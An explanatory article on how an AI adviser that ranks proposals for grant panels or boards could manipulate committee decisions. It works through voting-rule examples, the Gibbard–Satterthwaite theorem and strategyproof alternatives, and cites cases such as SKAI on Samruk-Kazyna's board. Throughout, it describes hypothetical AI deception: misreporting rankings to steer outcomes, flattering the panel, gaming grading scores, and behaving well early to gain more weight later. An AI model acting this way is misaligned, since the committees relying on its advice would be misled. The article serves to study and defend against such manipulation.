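# Manipulation of AI advisers' rankings in committee decisions

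## What an AI adviser's ranking does in a committee

An AI system that ranks options for a committee manipulates the decision when it reports a false ranking and so gets a result it prefers. This has become a practical concern because bodies that award grants or approve investments have started to take recommendations from AI systems. The relevant theory is much older and comes from two fields. Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, and mechanism design is the study of rules that produce good results when people have private information and differing interests. Most work in both fields is about human voters, experts and jurors, and some of it assumes a participant who can receive money or lose a reputation.

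Suppose a foundation can fund one of three proposals, A, B and C, and a panel of three people will choose. Before they meet, an AI system reads the proposals and reports the ranking A, B, C, best first. We call the system the adviser, whether or not it has a vote, and the people the committee. The members' own rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The effect of the adviser's report depends on the decision rule, the fixed procedure that turns ballots and reports into a decision.

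### How a ranking enters the decision

The foundation could count the report as a fourth ballot. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot and elects the option with the highest total. Under this rule, the members' own ballots give every proposal 3 points, and the adviser's ballot puts A ahead. The foundation could also use the report as a tie-breaking rule, which picks one option when several come out level. It could use the report to set the order in which the panel votes on pairs, or to draw up a shortlist. Or the members could read the report and then vote as they please.

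| What the panel does with the report A, B, C | How the vote goes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as a ballot (Borda) | A 5, B 4, C 3 | A |
| Breaks ties with it (Borda) | All on 3; the adviser's first choice wins | A |
| Votes only on its top two | A beats B, 2 to 1 | A |
| Votes on pairs in its order, winner stays on | A beats B, then C beats A, each 2 to 1 | C |
| Reads it before voting | Depends on who changes their mind | Open |

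When the panel votes on pairs in the adviser's order, the adviser's last choice wins. If the adviser would rather see A funded, it does better to report B, C, A, because B then beats C and A beats B. That report is a misreport, meaning that it differs from the adviser's true ranking, the order it would report if the report had no effect on anything the adviser is trying to achieve. It is also a manipulation, because the adviser prefers its result to that of reporting truthfully. The members' views in this example form a perfect cycle, which gives the adviser more room to manipulate than it would usually have. It has less room when the panel has a clear favourite, although a shortlist can still exclude that favourite.

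Grant-making offers a well-documented case of an AI adviser helping to draw up a shortlist. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona has piloted an algorithm that looks for immature proposals before peer review and suggests that a human overseer remove them, according to the foundation's own 2024 account by Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer. According to a summary of the article *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the system flagged 122 of 714 biomedical applications in one year's round. Two human reviewers put 46 of those back and rejected the other 76. Of the 638 proposals that went on to specialist review, 34 won funding. The listing site fundsforNGOs also describes an algorithm and two human evaluators for the call that closed on 19 November 2025.

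The humans overruled 38% of the flags, so their review is a real check. The flags kept the remaining 76 applications from going to specialists. It is harder to tell whether this changed who got the money, because no specialist read those applications. The foundation says they had no chance, but at the average success rate they would have won about four of the grants.

Advice before a vote works differently, because no fixed procedure links the advice to the result. Game theorists call the extreme case cheap talk, meaning communication that is free to send, cannot be verified and binds nobody. A ranking with checkable reasons is more than cheap talk. Boards have also tried using AI as an adviser. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, describes Aiden Insight, a system that International Holding Company of Abu Dhabi seated as a board observer in 2024. It follows live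 discussions and offers analysis and recommendations.

The board in Ospanov's title has gone further and given its system a vote. In *First in the Region* (2025), Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as an independent digital director "with voting rights". The system draws on board decisions since 2008 and other internal papers. Marabai (2025) reported in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that its vote would extend to strategic, financial and governance matters. According to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report for 2025, SKAI was elected on 26 September and attended six of the seven meetings that followed.

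The legal standing of that vote is in dispute. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported in January 2026 on a letter from Kazakhstan's financial regulator, which an association of minority shareholders had published. The regulator wrote that only a natural person may be a director of a joint-stock company, whoever owns it. According to Ospanov, the fund told the association that the law on the fund lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov replies that this settles who elects directors but not who is eligible. The fund has kept SKAI in place. *Board of Directors*, from Samruk-Kazyna's sustainability report, lists the system alongside a member who joined in April 2026.

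### Influence and success

Influence is the probability that a change in the adviser's report changes the committee's decision. An adviser is successful when the committee makes the decision the adviser preferred. An adviser can often be successful without having any influence, because the committee might have made the same decisions whatever the adviser reported.

Take two options and an adviser that votes beside two members, each of whom might as well be tossing a fair coin. The members disagree half the time, and then the adviser's ballot settles the matter. The other half of the time they agree and outvote it. Its influence is therefore 1/2. Its success rate is higher, because when the members agree they land on its preferred option half the time by luck. Writing *I* for influence and *S* for success,

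*S* = *I* + (1 − *I*)/2 = (1 + *I*)/2,

which gives 3/4 here. With *I* = 0 the formula still gives 1/2. An adviser whom everyone ignores sees its favourite win every other vote.

Agreement can mislead even more than that about an adviser's influence. Suppose three members decide by majority, and the adviser adds a fourth ballot that always matches the majority's choice. The adviser agrees with every decision, but removing its ballot would change none of them. The rule gives it some influence, because it could force a tie by opposing a two-to-one majority, but an adviser that always votes with the majority never uses that influence.

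SKAI's published record looks much like this. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) reports remarks by the fund's managing director for digitalisation at a government briefing. He said that each board meeting considers three to seven questions, that SKAI gives a conclusion on each, and that it had voted "for" on practically all of them, as had the other members. The board decides by simple majority, and going by the membership and attendance in the annual report, no vote in late 2025 can have had more than seven ballots. If the other six members each voted by coin toss, they would split three to three in 20 of 64 cases, so SKAI's ballot would decide 31% of votes. If each instead approved items independently with probability 0.95, SKAI's ballot would break an even split about once in 470 votes.

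Besides voting, SKAI may have influenced the decision by persuading members with its conclusions. It is unclear from BAQ.KZ's report of the briefing whether any member read the conclusions before voting or changed a vote because of them. A tally of matching votes can't settle this, so someone would have to compare decisions made with the conclusions to decisions made without them or with altered ones.

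In September 2026, UKRI, the United Kingdom's public research funder, announced a trial that will compare what an AI system would have concluded about past applications with the decisions its panels made. The trial will measure agreement between the two, but it cannot show what panels would do if they saw the system's conclusions.

### What an adviser may be after

When we say that an AI adviser "wants" or "prefers" something, we mean that whatever shapes its reports, in training or in use, favours reports that lead to that thing. This need not mean that the adviser has desires.

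An AI adviser may be pursuing a particular outcome, such as funding for proposal A. It gains from misreporting its ranking only where it has influence on the panel's decision. If the panel never reads the ranking, a false one helps the adviser no more than a true one.

It may be after a high score, and then it needs no influence at all. Suppose its own assessment puts A first, it expects the panel to choose B, and the foundation grades it on how often its first choice matches the panel's. It should report B. The misreport pays even if the panel opens the envelope only after the vote. Whether scoring rewards honesty depends on the formula. A proper scoring rule is a reward for probability forecasts whose expected value is highest when the forecaster states its real belief. One example pays 1 − (*x* − *q*)², where *q* is the stated probability that a project succeeds and *x* is 1 if it does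 and 0 if it does not. For a forecaster who believes the probability is *p*, the expected reward works out as

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²,

and only the last term depends on the report. It vanishes when *q* = *p*. A formula that looks just as reasonable, paying *q* after a success and 1 − *q* after a failure, has no such property. With a belief of 0.6 the expected reward is 0.4 + 0.2*q*, so the best report is certainty.

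The adviser may instead be trying to gain more weight in later decisions. A foundation might, for example, double the weight of the adviser's ballot next year if this year's recommendations look good. The adviser could then rank the safe proposals first this year, giving up a result it favours, and use the added weight on a later decision that is more important to its aims. Anyone who looked only at this year's ranking would see good behaviour.

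These aims can mix. UKRI's retrospective trial removes the first almost completely, because no ranking the system reports can change an award that a panel has already made. The trial therefore nearly meets the condition in the definition of a true ranking. It falls slightly short because a system that does well may be used further, and the system or its maker may be aiming for that.

### Error, random variation and flattery

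Manipulation is only one possible cause of a ranking that looks false. Suppose the adviser reports the proposals in the order B, C, A, but the members know that A is best.

The adviser may have misread A's budget, in which case B, C, A is its true ranking under the definition but is still wrong. Where an objective order of merit exists, an honest adviser can make large errors that consistently favour some proposals over others. *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, in the same summary, describes the "la Caixa" system as learning from successful past applications, and such a system could mark down good proposals that resemble none of them. Mari Moora, vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, raised a similar worry about an Estonian plan to test AI evaluation of funding applications, asking in ERR News' *Prorector* that unconventional and high-risk ideas get fair treatment. Such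 unfairness would be serious, even though it would involve no manipulation.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an AI adviser can rank identical proposals differently from one run to the next. When this happens, it makes more sense to treat the order the adviser gives most often as its true ranking, and a single odd run shows very little.

Flattery is harder to classify. A flattering adviser moves its report towards what the committee seems to want, while an adviser seeking a particular outcome tries to move the committee. By the definitions above, flattery is still a misreport, and it becomes a manipulation if the system does it to gain approval, a good rating or a renewed contract. Users can produce a similar effect themselves. *AI as executive advisor* (Engelland, 2026), written for Thomson Reuters, which sells AI products, recounts how the chief executive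 of the games company Krafton disliked a warning from his head of corporate development. He asked ChatGPT how to avoid a $250 million payout, followed its plan, and lost in a Delaware court. Engelland treats this as a leader seeking out an AI that agreed with him. The system answered the question he asked, and the account does not show that it bent its assessment to please him.

An experimenter can distinguish random variation, flattery, honest error and manipulation in an adviser's rankings by changing one thing at a time. Repeated runs on the same input show how much the ranking varies at random. If the experimenter then changes only the committee's announced preference, a flattering adviser should change its ranking to match. If the experimenter changes only the decision rule, an honest adviser has no reason to change its ranking, even a mistaken one, while a manipulating adviser should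 shift towards the ranking that serves its goal under the new rule. The direction of the shift matters because a language model may also react to the wording of the new rule. Experiments are needed to establish whether such systems do shift in the direction that serves their goals.

### Where the incentives come from

Human panellists bring their own interests to a committee, but an AI system's incentives must have a more specific source. There are three main possible sources.

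Training is one way an AI adviser's ranking can become biased. Developers commonly train language models with a reward, which means that a scoring process rates the outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If raters preferred rankings that matched their own opinions, the finished system will tend to produce such rankings, even without planning to. This training happens before the committee meets, and the committee may know nothing about it.

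An AI adviser's ranking also depends on the goal in its instructions. FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants* reported in 2026 that the White House budget office was exploring the use of AI to identify grants out of line with the administration's priorities. Its director, Russell Vought, told a House subcommittee that such a tool would not replace the agency officials who make the determination, and that he did not think the government had awarded a contract for it yet. A system instructed to do this would rank a worthy project low if it did not fit those priorities. Officials who knew the instruction would read the ranking correctly, but a panel that took it for an assessment of merit would be misled.

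The maker controls a system's training and often part of its instructions, so its commercial interest can enter through either. A firm that sells a ranking system might also have a stake in one of the applicants. Ownership can create similar ties without any sale. SKAI runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio, and uses a language model that the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns. The board on which it votes approves related-party transactions. These ties are a reason to ask about SKAI's independence, but they are not evidence that its vote is slanted. The people who operate a system also matter, partly because whoever selects its papers influences its conclusion. Ospanov points out that humans must load SKAI's papers and may have to sign its ballots when the board votes in absentia, as it did at 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025.

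### What stands in for a payment

A committee can impose consequences on human advisers for bad advice. Moora observed that human experts answer personally for their assessments, must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and put their reputations at risk. Members of the Samruk-Kazyna board must also declare conflicts, and they do not vote where they have one. An AI system has no money or career to lose. The closest equivalents to payment are reward in training, which makes some reports more likely in future, and continued use, which keeps one system in service while another is dropped.

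A mechanism is a decision rule together with any payments, scores or future weights attached to the reports. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Ordinary voting over three or more options cannot meet this standard. A mechanism is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is a best choice under stated assumptions about beliefs and the others' behaviour. Often the assumption is that everyone else reports truthfully too, which makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by deviating alone. There may also be other equilibria in which everyone misreports.

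Rubi, an economics doctoral student who set up a reading group on mechanism design for AI safety, wrote that many safety researchers were enthusiastic about these tools but that relatively little work had combined the two fields. One mundane difficulty is that scoring changes a system's rankings only if the scores have some effect on the system. The foundation could adopt a proper scoring rule, grade every forecast and record the totals in a spreadsheet. But if nobody retrains the system on the totals, its instructions don't include them, and the foundation renews the contract regardless, the next ranking will be the same as it would have been without scoring, even though honesty provably maximises the expected score.

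The scores matter only if they affect whatever shapes the report. The developer could train on them, though a few dozen grades from one panel may have little effect compared with the rest of the training. The operator could describe the scoring in the instructions, but this helps only if training has made the system act on such rewards. The foundation could drop systems that score badly, which would press makers to build more honest ones, though they may not know how. Any reward must also go to the party responsible for the slant, since a bonus for the maker will not correct one that comes from the operator's instructions.

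The decision rule binds the committee and needs no response from the adviser. If a foundation stops using the ranking to draw up shortlists and has its panel read every proposal, the ranking can no longer affect which proposals the panel reads, whether or not the system is manipulating it.

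## Rankings counted as a ballot

If a committee counts the adviser's report as a ballot, the report has influence even if no member reads it. Suppose four members use the Borda count to choose one of four proposals, and the adviser's ranking counts as a fifth ballot. Each ballot gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points to the proposals in the order it ranks them. Two members rank the proposals B, A, D, C, one ranks them B, A, C, D, and one ranks them A, B, C, D. The adviser's true ranking is also A, B, C, D.

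| Proposal | Points from the members | Total if the adviser reports A, B, C, D | Total if it reports A, C, D, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 |

B wins if the adviser reports its true ranking, but A wins if the adviser falsely moves B from second place to last, even though three of the four members put B first. A has 12 points in both cases because the adviser ranks it first either way, so the result changes only because B loses points. Anyone who checked only which proposal the adviser recommended would find nothing wrong, since A really is its first choice.

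This weakness was known in Borda's own time. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, recounts that the French Academy of Sciences tried Borda's method and abandoned it because members could manipulate it. Borda replied that his scheme was "intended for only honest men".

### What the adviser has to know

The adviser could choose the right misreport only because it knew how the others would vote. Grossi notes that the standard definition of manipulation assumes this knowledge. The assumption is unrealistic in general but reasonable for small committees, and it is the cautious choice when nobody can tell how much a manipulator knows. An AI adviser such as SKAI might be able to predict members' votes from its record of past board decisions.

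A wrong guess about the members' rankings can leave the adviser worse off. Suppose that two members actually rank the proposals B, C, A, D and the other two C, B, A, D. An honest report gives B 12 points, C 11 and A 7, so B wins. The report A, C, D, B gives C 12 points and B 10, so C wins and the adviser gets its third choice instead of its second.

Say the adviser puts probability *p* on the ballots in the table and 1 − *p* on these. It values A at 1, B at *u* and C at *v*. The misreport pays when

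*p*(1 − *u*) > (1 − *p*)(*u* − *v*).

If the values are evenly spaced, the adviser needs to be more than 50% confident that A is the real rival to B. If it values A highly and B and C almost equally, it needs much less confidence.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Changing the rule can protect a particular committee. Under plurality, which elects the option with the most first places, the adviser could not have overturned B's three first places. But plurality can also be manipulated. Grossi describes a vote in the Roman senate in which 102 senators favoured one outcome, 101 a second and 100 a third. The last group liked the leading outcome least, so they voted for the second, which won.

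Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every reasonable rule has such openings. Their theorem concerns rules that meet four conditions:

- The rule names exactly one winner for every set of ballots and leaves nothing to chance.
- Voters may submit any ranking of the options.
- At least three options can win, each under some set of ballots.
- The rule is strategyproof, so no voter can ever gain by misreporting.

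Any rule that meets all four is a dictatorship. One voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins, whatever the others report.

*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) specifies that the number three refers to possible winners. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a rule that can only ever elect two proposals, even if the ballot lists ten. Where it does apply, it guarantees that for some set of ballots, some participant can gain by submitting a false ranking. It doesn't establish how often such ballots will come up, or whether that participant will be the adviser or a committee member.

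### Menus

The reason behind the theorem is easier to see if we hold the members' ballots fixed and list every proposal that the adviser could get elected by some report. We call this list the adviser's menu. In the Borda example, C and D have 2 points each from the members and could reach 5 at most, so neither can win. The adviser can elect B by reporting honestly and A by reporting A, C, D, B, so its menu is A and B. It prefers A, but its honest ballot elects B. It gains by lying because the rule does not give it its favourite from its menu when it reports honestly.

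A strategyproof rule must always give each voter its favourite from the menu. Otherwise, the voter could gain by misreporting, using whichever ballot leads to that favourite. Conversely, any rule that always gives each voter its favourite from the menu is strategyproof. The others' ballots alone fix the menu, so a voter who already gets the best thing on it can't gain from a different ballot. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) state this as a lemma in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* and credit the idea to Barberà and Peleg (1990). They study the reverse of our subject, people who might misreport their preferences to shape an AI system, but the argument is the same whoever casts the ballot.

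With three or more possible winners, it is very hard to give every voter its favourite from a menu at the same time. In the smallest case, one member and the adviser choose among A, B and C under a strategyproof rule that lets any of the three win. Grossi proves that such a rule never elects an option that all voters rank below the same other option. So an option that both voters put first wins. When the member puts A first, A must be on the adviser's menu, because the adviser can make A win by also putting it first.

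A strategyproof rule cannot offer a menu with A and B but not C when the member reports A, C, B. If it did, an adviser that ranks C, B, A would get B, which is the last choice of a member who truly ranks A, C, B. That member would do better to report C first, because both voters would then agree on C.

Suppose the member ranks A, B, C and the menu is again A and B. If reporting A, C, B instead would remove B from the menu, the member can gain by this false report. Against an adviser that ranks B, A, C, an honest report produces B and the false one produces A. If B would stay on the menu, C must be on it too, because we have just ruled out a menu of only A and B for that report. A member whose true ranking is A, C, B then has a reason to lie. Against an adviser that ranks C, A, B, an honest report produces C, while reporting A, B, C reduces the menu to A and B and produces A.

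The same reasoning excludes a menu of A and C, so the adviser's menu contains either the member's first choice alone or all three options. Further comparisons of this kind show that whichever of these holds for one of the member's ballots holds for all of them. The member is a dictator if the menu always contains only the member's first choice, and the adviser is a dictator if it always contains all three options. Proofs for larger committees can build on the two-voter case, for example by treating members who vote alike as a single voter.

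Grossi also gives a quick test that every strategyproof rule must pass. The winner must never switch from one option to another while every voter keeps those two in the same order. Borda fails this test in the opening example, where the misreport switches the winner from B to A even though none of the five ballots changes its order of A and B.

### Giving up a premise

A committee that does not want a dictator has to give up one of the other conditions.

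The committee could restrict itself to two options and use majority rule. If the adviser's ballot is decisive, its menu holds both options and an honest vote gets the one it prefers. If its ballot is not decisive, the menu holds one option and its vote cannot change the result. According to May's theorem, which Grossi presents, majority rule is the only rule for two options and an odd number of voters that always picks one winner, treats voters alike, treats the options alike and never makes an option lose because it has gained support. If the panel in the example had limited itself to A and B beforehand, B would have won by three votes to two.

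The drawbacks are that C and D could not have won, however good they were, and that someone has to choose the pair. If the adviser's ranking helps to choose the pair, manipulation becomes possible again at that stage.

Many boards already vote on one yes-or-no question at a time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that voting separately on each question stays strategyproof under their assumptions, in which a participant's benefits add up across questions. SKAI's votes on individual board items would meet this condition if the items are independent, and SKAI then could not gain by voting falsely on any of them. Items that share a budget are not independent. If approving one project uses up the money for the next, SKAI might gain by voting against a project it rates highly.

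The panel could instead restrict which preferences voters may have. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, reviews decades of attempts to get round the theorem and finds that most ended in even stronger impossibility theorems, with restricted preferences as the exception. The best-known restriction applies when the options lie on a line. Suppose the panel is setting the size of a grant. Each participant has an ideal amount, or peak, and prefers the nearer of any two amounts on the same side of it. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Under the median rule, everyone reports a peak and the panel picks the middle one.

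Suppose the members' peaks are 10, 20, 40 and 40 thousand euros and the adviser's is 50. The median is 40, and it stays there if the adviser reports 90 or 500. If the adviser reports 30, the median falls to 30, and if it reports 20 or less, the median falls to 20. The adviser can therefore move the median anywhere from 20 to 40, and an honest report gets it the amount in that range closest to its peak. Averaging would not protect the panel in this way, because the adviser could raise the result from 32 to exactly 50 by reporting 140 instead of its true peak.

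The median rule cannot help a panel choose between a malaria trial and a telescope, because most proposals do not lie on a line that all participants would recognise. It also depends on the adviser's preferences being single-peaked, which the panel cannot check. Suppose the adviser favours a project that needs 50 and is useless at 40, so that below 50 the adviser prefers to spend as little as possible. It then prefers 20 to 40, and it gets 20 by reporting zero. The median also ignores how far away a peak is. If the adviser has good evidence that anything under 45 will fail, its report of 50 still has the same effect as any other number above 40.

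The panel could also use random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and funds its first choice. An honest voter gets its favourite if its ballot is drawn, and the other ballots have no effect, so nobody can gain by lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues also point out that when all the voters agree, their choice wins. In the example, B would win with probability 3/5 and A with probability 2/5.

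This lets the adviser decide alone in one meeting out of five. If its favourite were D, which no member ranks above third, D would still get the grant a fifth of the time. The method also rules out compromise, since a proposal that everyone ranks second can never win.

A different lottery draws two proposals at random and holds a majority vote between them. It is strategyproof because each possible vote has only two options. In the example, it funds B half the time, A a third of the time and C a sixth of the time. The adviser can never impose a choice on its own, but even if everyone agrees on the best of four proposals, the draw leaves it out half the time.

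A committee that trusts its members and worries only about the adviser can have a less demanding aim. The theorem rules out protection against every voter at once, but the menu argument shows how to build a rule under which one particular voter cannot gain by misreporting. The members' ballots determine a menu of proposals, and the one the adviser ranks highest wins. Suppose the menu consists of every proposal within two points of the leader on the members' own Borda scores. In the example, those are B with 11 and A with 9, so the adviser reports honestly and gets A.

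This removes the adviser's reason to lie by giving it what it would have lied to get. If that is too much power, the panel can narrow the menu. With a margin of one point, only B would be on it. By the theorem, someone must still be able to manipulate the result, and here the members can. Under the wider margin, one of the members who rank B, A, D, C could report B, D, C, A, which would cut A's score to 7 and drop it from the menu.

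### Committees that produce a whole ranking

Some committees need a ranking, not just a winner. A hiring committee may want to know whom to approach if its first choice declines, and a foundation may fund proposals in order until the money runs out. A ranking carries more information than a single winner, so one might hope that some rule for combining rankings is strategyproof.

To check this, we need to know when a voter prefers one output ranking to another. The usual approach uses the Kendall tau distance, or Kemeny distance, which is the number of pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite orders. The distance between A, B, C and B, A, C is 1. Four options make six pairs, so two rankings of them are at most 6 apart. Lederer assumes that each voter wants the output to be as close as possible to its own true ranking.

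The most prominent method for combining rankings is the Kemeny rule, which outputs the ranking with the smallest total distance to all the ballots. Lederer gives an example in which one of five voters manipulates the rule. Suppose that voter is the adviser. The four members report ABCD, CDAB, DBAC and ADCB, and the adviser's true ranking is BCDA. If the adviser reports honestly, the rule outputs DABC, which has a total distance of 13, compared with 14 for CDAB. If the adviser instead swaps its top two and reports CBDA, the total for CDAB falls to 13 and the total for DABC rises to 14, so the rule outputs CDAB. The distance between the output and the adviser's true ranking falls from 4 to 3.

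The lie moves C from last place to first and B, the adviser's real favourite, from third to last. Whether the adviser would want this depends on how many proposals the foundation can fund. If it can fund one, C replaces D, and the adviser prefers C. If it can fund two, C replaces A, which is an even bigger improvement for the adviser. If it can fund three, C replaces B, so the adviser would do better to rank honestly. Kendall tau distance doesn't reflect this difference because it counts all pairs equally.

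Lederer's main theorem covers far more than the Kemeny rule. It concerns three properties: treating all voters alike, ranking one option above another whenever every voter does, and being strategyproof in terms of Kendall tau distance. No rule has all three if there are at least five options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four. With three options or fewer, a rule can have all three, because the Kemeny rule with suitable tie-breaking is strategyproof.

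The proof began with a computer search. For five options and two voters there are 14,400 sets of ballots, each with up to 120 possible outputs. Lederer wrote the three requirements as one logical formula with 227,880 variables and more than 59 million clauses, and a solver showed that no assignment of the variables satisfies it. A similar search gave the same result for four options and four voters. The results extend to larger cases because a rule that worked there would also yield a rule for the smaller ones. One could add dummy options at the bottom of every ballot to reach the larger number of options, and copy each ballot the same number of times to reach the larger number of voters. A written proof of the first result runs to more than 20 pages, so a separate proof-checking program verified the whole theorem step by step.

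The impossibility does not cover our panel of four members and an adviser ranking four proposals. For five voters and four options, the same kind of search found rules that meet all three requirements. But a panel would probably also want a rule that prevents the adviser from reversing a preference all four members share. The corresponding condition, which Lederer calls near unanimity, requires the output to follow any preference that all voters but one share. If a rule must also satisfy this condition, the impossibility extends to odd numbers of voters from three upwards, with five or more options.

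The same reasoning extends the result to our panel. If we hold the adviser's ballot fixed, a rule with near unanimity becomes a rule for the four members that respects their unanimous preferences. If the original rule is strategyproof and treats voters alike, the new rule has both properties, but the main theorem rules out such a rule for four voters and four options.

The majority's preferences on each pair of options sometimes fit together into a ranking. Lederer shows that, with four options and at least three voters, no rule that always outputs this ranking when it exists can be strategyproof. The result also holds for more options, given enough voters.

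A committee with an AI adviser could drop equal treatment more easily than any other requirement, since it has no obligation to be fair to the adviser. Dropping it helps less when the committee chooses a single winner, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem needs only the absence of a dictator, but it helps considerably when the outcome is a whole ranking. Lederer cites Athanasoglou and colleagues, who constructed strategyproof rules that respect unanimous preferences, have no dictator and treat voters unequally. It is not yet known whether any such rule would suit a working committee.

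A narrower definition of a gain also helps. Under the Kemeny rule, a voter cannot misreport its ranking to obtain one strictly between its true ranking and the output it would get by reporting honestly. In the example, the adviser could get C above D and C above A, as in its true ranking, only by giving up B above C, which the honest output already had right.

### How much a false ranking can gain

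A committee that must accept some manipulation will want to know how much a voter can gain by lying. Lederer measures this with the incentive ratio, which compares how many pairs the output ranks as the voter truly does when the voter lies and when it is honest. A rule's incentive ratio is the largest value of the first count divided by the second, over all sets of ballots and all lies. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1.

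Borda and plurality are both positional scoring rules, which give an option points according to its position on each ballot. For three or more options, every such rule has an unbounded incentive ratio, because a voter who agrees with the output on no pair of options can still gain by misreporting, and any gain divided by zero counts as infinite.

This is often less serious than it sounds. Suppose three members rank four proposals D, C, B, A and one ranks them C, D, B, A, while the adviser's true ranking is A, B, C, D. Honest Borda totals are D 11, C 10, B 6 and A 3, so the output is the exact reverse of the adviser's ranking. If the adviser instead reports C, A, B, D, then C gets 12 points against 11 for D, and the output becomes C, D, B, A. The number of pairs on which the output agrees with the adviser's true ranking rises from zero to one. The ratio is infinite, but the only gain is that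 the adviser's third choice now ranks above its fourth. Larger gains do occur. Lederer notes that under rules like Borda, where every position is worth less than the one above it, a voter can go from agreeing with the output on no pairs to agreeing on about *m*²/4 of them, where *m* is the number of options, which is about half of all pairs.

The Kemeny rule does better in one respect, because a voter who disagrees with the output on every pair cannot change the output. Its ratio is still large. With ten options, and so 45 pairs, it lies between 35 and 45.

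The Minimal Compromise rule, which orders options by the worst position any voter gives them, has the lowest ratio in the study, *m* − 2. A committee should hesitate to adopt it for that reason. In the opening Borda example, A and B would tie under this rule, since nobody ranks either below second. The adviser could break the tie by putting B last, which would drop B to the level of C and D. One ballot can do this to any proposal, so although the rule limits the relative gain from lying, it gives each voter something close to a veto.

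### How many honest votes a lie is worth

For rules that choose a single winner, Berker and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on how voters compare rankings. Instead of lying, a voter could try to get more votes for its honest opinion. The measure is the number of extra copies of the honest ballot that would help the voter as much as its best lie.

In the opening example, the adviser's lie got A elected. If the panel had instead added one more copy of the adviser's honest ballot, A and B would have tied at 15 points each. With two more copies, A would have won 18 to 17. If ties go to B, the lie therefore helped A as much as two extra honest ballots would have.

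The manipulation leverage of a rule, for a given number of voters, is the smallest number *k* such that *k* or more extra honest ballots give a voter a result at least as good as any misreport could. This must hold for every set of ballots, every voter and every way of breaking ties, so leverage is a worst-case measure. A strategyproof rule has a leverage of zero.

For the Borda count, the leverage is at most *m* − 2, however many voters there are. Suppose the adviser prefers A to B and a lie makes A win instead of B. The adviser's honest ballot puts A at least one point ahead of B, and a false ballot can put A at most *m* − 1 points ahead, so the lie improves A's position against B by at most *m* − 2 points. Each extra honest ballot improves it by at least one point, so *m* − 2 of them improve it at least as much as the lie does. The full proof also has to deal with ties and with other options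 that might overtake both.

Plurality has a leverage of (*n* − 1)/2, rounded up, where *n* is the number of voters. The large values come from rules with several stages or conditions. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, transfers its votes to those voters' next choices, and repeats until one option is left. A single false ballot can decide which option survives an early round. In the worst case, to do as well honestly, the voter would need *n* − 1 copies of its honest ballot, enough to become a majority on its own. Black's rule elects the option that beats every other one head to head, or uses Borda if there is no such option. It also has a leverage of *n* − 1, even though Borda's is low.

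| Rule | Leverage | 5 ballots, 4 options | 5 ballots, 10 options | 101 ballots, 4 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | *m* − 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Plurality | (*n* − 1)/2, rounded up | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| Instant runoff | *n* − 1 | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| Black's rule | *n* − 1 | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| Equal points for first and second place | Unbounded | Unbounded | Unbounded | Unbounded |

The last row follows from how such rules count ballots. Extra honest ballots add the same amount to the scores of a voter's first and second choices, so they never change the difference between the two. A false ballot that moves the second choice to the bottom can change that difference.

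Berker and colleagues also prove that any fixed limit on a rule's leverage that holds for every number of voters must be at least *m* − 2, provided the rule treats voters alike and lets every option win under some set of ballots. Borda achieves exactly *m* − 2, so they call it optimal.

That conclusion applies to large electorates, but committees are small. With *m* options and *n* ballots, Borda has the lowest leverage among positional scoring rules only when *m* − 2 is smaller than (*n* − 1)/2. Otherwise, plurality does at least as well. With five ballots, the two rules are tied at four options, and plurality does better with five or more. Grant panels usually have more proposals than members, so plurality usually has lower leverage than Borda for them.

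The difference can be large. Suppose four members rank ten proposals. All of them put B first and A third, and each puts a different proposal second. The adviser prefers A, then B. If it ranks them honestly, the Borda count gives B 44 points and A 37. If it moves B to last place, B drops to 36 and A wins with 37. If ties go to B, the adviser would need eight additional honest ballots to get the same result. Under plurality, B would have four of the five first places, and the adviser could not change the outcome. But plurality ignores everything below first place, so a panel that uses it also loses most of the information in an honest adviser's ranking.

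Berker and colleagues see a basic conflict between low leverage and following majorities, because any rule that always elects a majority's first choice allows, for some sets of ballots, a lie with as much effect as a large share of the electorate. A panel with one AI adviser may reasonably accept this. In both Borda examples, a majority of all five ballots put B first, and a rule that respects majorities would have elected B whatever the adviser reported. The high figures for instant runoff and Black's rule come from contests in which no option has a majority of first places. A panel that mainly fears the adviser will overturn a clear human preference should therefore choose a rule that follows majorities, but leverage in close contests matters more if the panel expects its members to be split most of the time.

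Like the incentive ratio, leverage describes the worst case. It doesn't measure how often that case arises or how hard it is to work out a profitable lie. Only experiments on language models can show whether they would find and use such lies.

A panel could not reward an adviser's honesty with extra copies of its ballot, because it would have to know the adviser's true ranking already. Berker and colleagues consider a game with this kind of reward, in which every voter either reports falsely or reports honestly and receives *k* extra copies of its ballot. Under Borda with *k* = *m* − 2, no voter can do better than to be honest, whatever the others do. Under rules that follow majorities, in some cases with only three voters, no number of extra copies makes everyone's honesty an equilibrium.

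## Rankings read as advice before the vote

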